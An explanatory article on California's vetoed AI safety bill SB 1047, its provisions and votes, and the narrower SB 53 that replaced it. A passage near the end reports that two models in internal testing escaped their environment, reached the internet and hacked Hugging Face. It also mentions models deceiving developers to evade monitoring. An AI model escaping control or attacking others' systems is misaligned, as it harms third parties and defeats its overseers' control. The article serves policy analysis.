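# The mistaken belief that California's SB 1047 became law

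## Did SB 1047 become law?

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, did not become law. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to write a safety plan before training began and to be able to shut a model down. Both houses of the state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and the legislature did not override him. Some writers still cite the bill as a California statute, and others confuse it with SB 53, a narrower law on AI transparency that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

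### How a California bill becomes law

An ordinary bill needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. Bills that spend money or take effect immediately need 27 and 54, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. If the second house changes the text, the first house must approve the changes. The final text then goes to the governor as an enrolled bill, which has passed both houses but has no legal force.

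The governor can sign the bill, which makes it a statute, or veto it by returning it with objections to the house where it began. If he does neither within 12 days, the usual deadline, the bill becomes law without his signature. Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, which Justia's *California Constitution* reproduces, sets a different deadline for bills passed near the end of each two-year session. If the legislature passes a bill before 1 September of the second year and the governor still has it on or after that date, he has until 30 September to return it.

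SB 1047 fell under the later deadline. It reached Newsom on 9 September, so anyone who applied the 12-day rule would conclude that it had become law before he vetoed it. Under the correct rule, he vetoed it one day before the deadline. If he had not acted by 30 September, it would have become law without his signature.

The legislature can override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of each house's members, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. When a bill becomes law, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number, and lawyers then call it "chaptered". SB 1047 never received a chapter number.

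### Passage through the legislature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The dates and votes below come from the state's log of actions, as reproduced on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Official vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | – |
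| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
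| 29 August | Senate vote to accept the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Delivery to the governor | – |
| 29 September | Veto | – |

Legislators amended the bill ten times, five times in each house. The most consequential round came in August, which Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, describes as Wiener's response to advice from industry. The August amendments removed a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of a perjury charge for developers who falsely certified that they had complied. They also changed the legal test from an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm (the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties) to an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one, according to the official digests of each version reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. But they also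 tightened the bill by bringing the first compulsory outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

Opposition grew all the same. One senator had voted against the bill in May, and nine voted against the amended version in August.

Several accounts of the final votes differ from the official figures. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41–9. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reported 41–7 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reported 49–15 in the Assembly.

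The low Assembly counts most likely reflect a house rule on late votes. Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Vote Changes in the California Legislature* that Assembly members who missed a vote may add theirs later the same day if the outcome stays the same. Forty-one is exactly the number of votes a bill needs, so the reporters probably took the tally at the moment of passage. Wiener's figure adds up to the same 64 votes as the official count, so one member may have changed sides afterwards, or the press release may contain an error. The Senate is stricter and lets only the President pro Tempore and the minority floor leader add a vote once the result is announced. One such addition would raise the count from 29 to 30. The figures to cite are 48–16 for the Assembly and 30–9 for the Senate.

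### The veto and Wiener's reply

By September the bill had divided both the technology industry and the Democratic Party. Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, supported it. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules for the most advanced models should come from the federal government. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but did not endorse it. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Newsom called it one of those rare bills where the decision depends on how persuasive the last caller was.

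In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's choosing which models to cover by the computing power and money used to train them. He thought the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so, in which case a law limited to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

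These complaints are compatible, since a poor measure of risk can err in both directions, but both are weaker than they first look. Newsom named no small model that posed the danger he described, and if such models do appear, that is at least as much a reason to widen the bill's coverage as to veto it. The point about settings works well for harms that come from a particular use, such as a bad decision on an insurance claim. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 was about, because someone could seek a general-purpose model's help with a biological weapon through an ordinary chat window.

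Newsom also objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. Bustamante's summary gives another reason for the veto, that the bill's application and consequences were unclear, but that reason does not appear in Newsom's message.

Newsom still supported some regulation. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role where national security was involved. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The same day, he announced that academic experts would help the state design safeguards. Their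 work led to a report that, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), SB 53 builds on.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of large companies and complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. He said that AI companies' voluntary promises to manage the risks were admirable but unenforceable, and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful systems with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill wasn't based on evidence, since leading AI researchers had helped write it.

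That last answer does not quite meet the objection. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. Their support is good evidence that the concern was serious, but it is not the study of capabilities that Newsom had asked for.

Wiener's complaint about timing was better supported. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while legislators could still change the text. They had amended it repeatedly between March and August, and at the end of August Newsom's spokesperson was still saying only that the governor would evaluate the bill when it reached his desk. Wiener was glad that Newsom accepted in his message that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them, and he said he looked forward to working with the expert group the following year.

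### The AI bills that Newsom did sign

SB 1047 was one of many AI bills on the governor's desk that month. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published on the day of the veto, states that he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days. However, the same announcement lists 18, which is also the count in MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. The counts may differ because two of the listed bills, AB 1831 and SB 1381, have identical descriptions. Both extend the child pornography statutes to material made or altered with AI. Readers may also see the number three, because DWT's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024), a law firm's note for clients, covers only three bills that the firm had discussed earlier.

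Among the bills that did become law:

- AB 2013 requires AI developers to post information about the data they used to train their systems.
- SB 942 requires developers of generative AI systems to build disclosures of origin into the content those systems produce, and to offer tools for detecting it.
- AB 2602 protects performers and other workers from contracts that allow a digital replica of their voice or likeness without a reasonably specific description of its uses, if they had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent them.

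Most of the package deals with particular uses of AI, in elections, health care, entertainment and schools, which is the kind of regulation Newsom favoured in his veto message. The bill closest in subject to SB 1047 is SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties. No bill in the package requires developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training or to be able to shut a model down, so none of them enacted SB 1047's main requirements.

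### The end of the override period

A vetoed bill returns to the house where it started, so SB 1047 went back to the Senate. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), dated 8 October, lists it as item 62, under the question of whether it should become law "notwithstanding the objections of the Governor". The list gives the required number of Senate votes as 27.

An override was unlikely, although the vote counts put it within reach. The Senate had approved the final text with 30 votes, three more than an override required. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the required 54, but 15 members had not voted. The Los Angeles Times called an override a major hurdle and said it would be unusual. Newsom also vetoed many other bills that year, nearly 16% of the roughly 1,200 the legislature passed, according to CalMatters (2024). Some members who voted for SB 1047 might also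 have hesitated to vote against a governor of their own party.

The calendar made an override even harder. The legislature's joint rules give members 60 days to consider a veto, not counting days when both houses are in recess. In the second year of a session, though, they have only until midnight on 30 November, when the constitution automatically ends the session. As Micheli (2024) explains in *Considering Vetoed Bills in California*, the houses had already gone into recess in 2024, so they would have had to call themselves back to vote on any veto. The new legislature, which convened on 2 December, had no authority to take up vetoed bills from the old one. The houses did not override Newsom's veto by 30 November, so it became final.

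Online records can still make the bill look undecided. The last action in the state's log, dated 29 September 2024, is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending", and no later entry records the end of the session. CalMatters shows the same line on its page for SB 1047, below the bill's current status, "Failed".

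## What would SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 would have put most of its duties on companies that train the largest AI models and left much of the technical detail to safety plans that those companies wrote themselves. The relevant text is the enrolled bill that Newsom vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Earlier drafts differ from it on important points, and much of the argument about the bill was about those drafts.

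### Covered models and critical harms

The main duties would have applied only to developers of a "covered model". A newly trained model would have counted if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have been the new model's developer.

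*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so Wiener's bill was aimed mainly at models that did not yet exist. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

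Training computation is a rough guide to a model's danger, and developers can find ways to use less of it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that building a new model from an existing one can reduce the computation needed by up to about 90%. Letting a finished model compute for longer on each question can also make up for less training. Their figures give some support to Newsom's concern about small models.

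The duties aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning any of the following if a covered model or a version of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
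- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the developer's model made no material contribution. Because of the words "ordinary person", harm from a bioweapon based on an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would still have counted, even though anyone could have looked the papers up. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, gives this explanation in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

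### Before training

Before training a model, a developer would have needed three things in place, including reasonable cybersecurity, strong enough for the model's risks, to keep skilled and well-funded attackers from stealing or misusing it.

Another was the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping training, the model itself and its derivatives (copies of the model, altered or not), as far as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill didn't specify the circumstances in which a shutdown would be required. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that the law must also settle who may stop a system and on what evidence, because a switch alone is not enough. SB 1047 would have required the switch but left most of those decisions to the developer.

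SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out the developer's precautions, a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown and how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year and publish it with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information and public safety. California's Attorney General could have requested the unredacted version.

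Several leading companies already had policies of this kind. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that other companies had none or were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It considered the duty to have a plan and be honest about it a major improvement "with very little downside".

### Before and after release

The next set of duties would have applied before a developer released a covered model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that kept a model for its own commercial use would therefore not have escaped them. It would have had to:

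- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have used or released the model.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A company could have met it without proving that nothing would go wrong. A court would have considered several factors, none decisive alone: the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how thoroughly the company had investigated the risks.

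Within 30 days of a model's first release, and every year afterwards, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail. From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Anthropic noted that developers would not have been required to follow the auditor's recommendations.

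Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. These events would have counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Anthropic thought the deadline was too short. *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading by thezvi, a supporter of the bill, replies that 72 hours is the usual limit for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

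### Computing clusters, whistleblowers and public bodies

Some duties would have applied to operators of large computing clusters, even if they trained no models themselves. These were clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at that speed could perform 10^26 operations in a little under 12 days. When a customer used enough computation to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the computers the customer was using.

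The whistleblower rules would have barred developers of covered models, and their contractors, from stopping employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. Employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the safety rules or that a model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection would have extended to corporate officers and to unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

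The Government Operations Agency would have drafted new computing thresholds, binding rules for audits and guidance on preventing critical harms, all subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but it would not have been binding. The governor would have chosen five of the board's members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other two members.

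The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would have given researchers and others wider access to computing power. A 14-member consortium would have planned it, preferably within the University of California. These provisions would have taken effect only once the state budget included money for them, so Newsom's signature alone would not have started even the planning.

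### Penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued for the bill's large fines. For a first violation, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The fines would have applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A late report that hurt nobody and posed no such threat would not have qualified. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, though. The summary in thezvi's guide ties the fines to critical harms, which makes them sound more limited than they were in the bill's text.

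Cluster operators and auditors would have faced smaller fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Some supporters thought these remedies were too weak. Thezvi acknowledges that a fine after a catastrophe may come too late, and that the developer may be unable to pay for the damage.

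### What the August 2024 amendments changed

Calvin's overview and the enrolled text show how far the August amendments altered the bill:

| Subject | Before August 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; its work split between the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency |
| False statements about compliance | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies |
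| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines on developers | Possible without harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the division | Published with redactions |
| Prices for computing | Uniform price schedules | No such duty |

Descriptions of an earlier version of the bill still circulate. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory includes the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) reproduces the 3 July version, with a note that newer ones exist. The legislature removed the division and the perjury penalty before the final votes, so any account that lists either as a final provision is based on an outdated draft.

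### Disputed claims about the text

Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four false or doubtful claims that opponents had made. Two were that developers would have to prove their models safe and that they could go to jail for honest mistakes. According to Brookings, neither was true even of the earlier drafts, because "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean certainty and perjury requires a deliberate lie. The other two concerned the shutdown duty and the bill's effect on small developers, and both are easy to check against the enrolled text.

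The best-known complaint about the shutdown requirement came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). Li argued that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control a model once they have released it for download. The bill's wording partly supported this argument when the article appeared on 6 August. The draft of 20 June limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but did not apply that limit to "a covered model". The August amendments extended the limit to covered models, so the enrolled bill would not have required a developer to shut down copies on other people's computers.

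thezvi calls the claim "pure misunderstanding or fabrication", which is fair as a verdict on the final text but not on the draft that Li was criticising. The legal scholar Mark Lemley still raised the difficulty of an effective "off switch" for open-source code in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, although he acknowledged that the bill had changed. The enrolled text does leave one loose end, since it never defines "controlled".

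Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a model would have counted as a developer only if both the computation and the cost exceeded the bill's thresholds. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to say that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". A start-up that spent $1 million adapting an open model would have had no duties as a developer. The bill could still have affected small companies indirectly if it had discouraged large ones from releasing models for them to build on.

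Brookings errs in the bill's favour when it states that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The bill set a similar condition for the large fines, but none like it for injunctions. Anthropic read the injunction clause as allowing the Attorney General to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred. Calvin adds that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the power would have been real but hard to use.

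### The objection that remains

The strongest objection to the enrolled bill concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but would still have had to take reasonable care that those copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings concedes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could really help someone make a biological weapon, a court might have decided there was no reasonable way to release its weights.

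The bill's drafting made this less clear. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy altered with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes cheap fine-tuning, the kind that removes safeguards for a few dollars. thezvi's guide assumes that the original developer would have been responsible for cheap modifications, which was probably the intention. In any case, the developer's tests would have had to cover later modifications.

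Dean Ball, a critic of the bill from the start, argues in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that it required compliance with safety standards that did not exist, and calls it "a kind of purgatory for open models". After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that the available tests and benchmarks were significantly underdeveloped, and that the bill would push developers to keep their most capable models closed.

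Supporters had a good answer to part of this. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener thought the $10 million threshold and the limits on the shutdown duty already reflected the open-source community's concerns. thezvi points out that developers who negligently enable a catastrophe can already be sued, and that if a company can't release a model without such negligence, the problem is the release.

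A negligence suit normally follows an injury, but SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release. A company with an open model close to that threshold would have had to guess whether a judge would later find the risk unreasonable, with no agreed tests and no way to recall the weights.

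## What does SB 53 require, and how does it differ from SB 1047?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about their safety practices and to report serious incidents. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, hire auditors or hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk, all of which SB 1047 would have required.

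### From the veto to the new law

After the veto, Newsom called on experts who became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047 the summer before. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the group's final report is from June 2025.

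Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical study of where AI was heading. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) described the new report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

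Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill. On 9 July he announced amendments based on the report. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the amendments as the country's first transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

The expanded bill was at first closer to SB 1047 than the final law is. It called the companies' plans "safety and security protocols", SB 1047's term, and required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the audit requirement and later replaced the protocols with "frontier AI frameworks". The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it became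 Chapter 138 of that year's statutes.

### Who has duties under SB 53

The enacted text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. There is no minimum training cost. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

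Under SB 53, a company that adapts someone else's model seems to count as a developer only if its own computation reaches the threshold, since the definition refers to the computing power the developer has used or intends to use. SB 1047 set a lower threshold for fine-tuning.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must:

- publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, covering such matters as intended uses and restrictions;
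- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models;
- let employees who work on such risks report serious dangers and violations of the law without punishment.

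Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they address that risk, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments, and every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They must also provide an anonymous channel for whistleblowers.

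SB 53 requires more than transparency, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of danger, the company breaks the law by releasing one. However, the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed only if third parties can use it, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for an internal model. The summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law.

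### The two texts side by side

The left-hand column follows the enrolled text from the California Legislature, and the right-hand column follows the law as enacted.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million; lower thresholds for fine-tuning | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
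| Harm defined | Critical harm: mass casualties or, for some causes, at least $500 million of damage | Catastrophic risk: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident |
| Testing | Assessment of every covered model before use or release | Large developers follow and publish their own approach |
| Shutdown | Ability to carry out a full shutdown | No requirement |
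| Release limits | No use or release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None, apart from limits in a large developer's own framework |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident deadlines | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then up to 30%; only for harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only; no harm needed |
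| Oversight body | New Board of Frontier Models, alongside the Attorney General | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General sues |
| CalCompute | 14-member consortium to plan it, if the state budget pays | The same, with a deadline one year later |

SB 53 and SB 1047 have much in common. Wiener wrote both, and both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Both require the developer to write its own safety plan, which it may redact before publication. Both also protect whistleblowers and require monthly updates to anyone who uses the internal reporting channel, and much of the CalCompute section is identical.

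The shared threshold is hard to reconcile with the veto message. A year after objecting to SB 1047's reliance on computing power and cost, Newsom signed a law that selects models by computing power and adds a test of company revenue, which is no better a measure of danger. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. The best defence of Newsom's change of mind is that a poorly chosen threshold does less damage when the law mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

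The definitions of harm differ in more than their dollar amounts. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or has escaped its developer's or user's control. If a criminal followed a model's precise instructions and caused $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the attack would therefore probably fall outside SB 53's definition, though it would have met SB 1047's.

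### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the computation costs $150 million.

Under SB 1047, the developer's revenue would not have mattered. Because the model exceeds both thresholds, the developer would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements, including the shutdown capability, the safety protocol, the limit on release and the yearly audits. The maximum fine would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

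Under SB 53, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents, be truthful in any statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. It does not have to write a framework or publish any risk assessment.

A smaller frontier developer faces no fine under SB 53 if it ignores its reporting duties. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to "a large frontier developer", and the law attaches no penalty of its own to most of the duties it sets for smaller ones. Employees who suffer retaliation can still sue, and the Attorney General might try to use another statute, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

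If the company's revenue rose to $2 billion, nothing would change under SB 1047, and the maximum fines would stay at $15 million and $45 million. Under SB 53, the company would become a large developer in the following calendar year. It would then have to publish and follow a framework, summarise its risk assessments and report on internal use. Each violation could cost it up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its revenue.

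SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's would have been, but easier to incur. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish its framework even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047's large fines would have applied to that failure only if it posed an imminent threat.

SB 53 also covers some models that SB 1047 would not have. At the example's price per operation, a model would need about 1.33 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. SB 1047 would not have applied below that figure, while SB 53 applies from 10^26. SB 53 is therefore not narrower in every respect, and the gap would widen as computing became cheaper.

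### A first step, or too large a concession?

Supporters defend SB 53 as a way of learning what to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, warns that regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while regulating too late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence, and the report calls it "a critical first step". Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's expert group, is among the report's writers, so it is partly the designers' assessment of their own work.

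Other states have taken a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with later laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, argues that the state traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 does omit SB 1047's shutdown duty, limit on releases and audits, which supports the claim about safety provisions.

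Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) objects that late amendments narrowed whom SB 53 protects. The successive digests confirm this: "an employee" became "a covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047's protection was not limited to such staff. But "illusion" goes too far, because other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. They lack only SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

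The critics' best evidence came in July 2026, when two models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the episode. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that nothing in the episode triggered a duty under SB 53.

The reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Wiener told the same outlet that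 Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

Wiener is probably right on this point. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own as a safety incident, even if no one was injured. If the models were large enough to be covered, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the escape unless it could argue that the event had not demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That would have been hard to argue after a break-in at another company. It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the escape.

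### SB 53 in December 2026

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin quotes OpenAI's definition of such an incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the July hack but would exclude an escape in which the model didn't affect anyone else's systems.

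The request came late in the legislative year. Newsom's deadline for signing the session's bills was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, the Carnegie report still listed getting better information on serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks. The Attorney General does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53.

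Officials are still putting the law into practice. Developers send their incident reports and internal-use summaries through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the department's first recommendations, which the legislature would have to enact. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised incident summaries on the same date.

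Some of what SB 53 left out has returned in new bills. On 7 December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a proposal, backed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, for "speed limits" on AI development. None of these bills has become law, and no California statute requires frontier developers to maintain the kind of full-shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

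### The audit laws of September 2026

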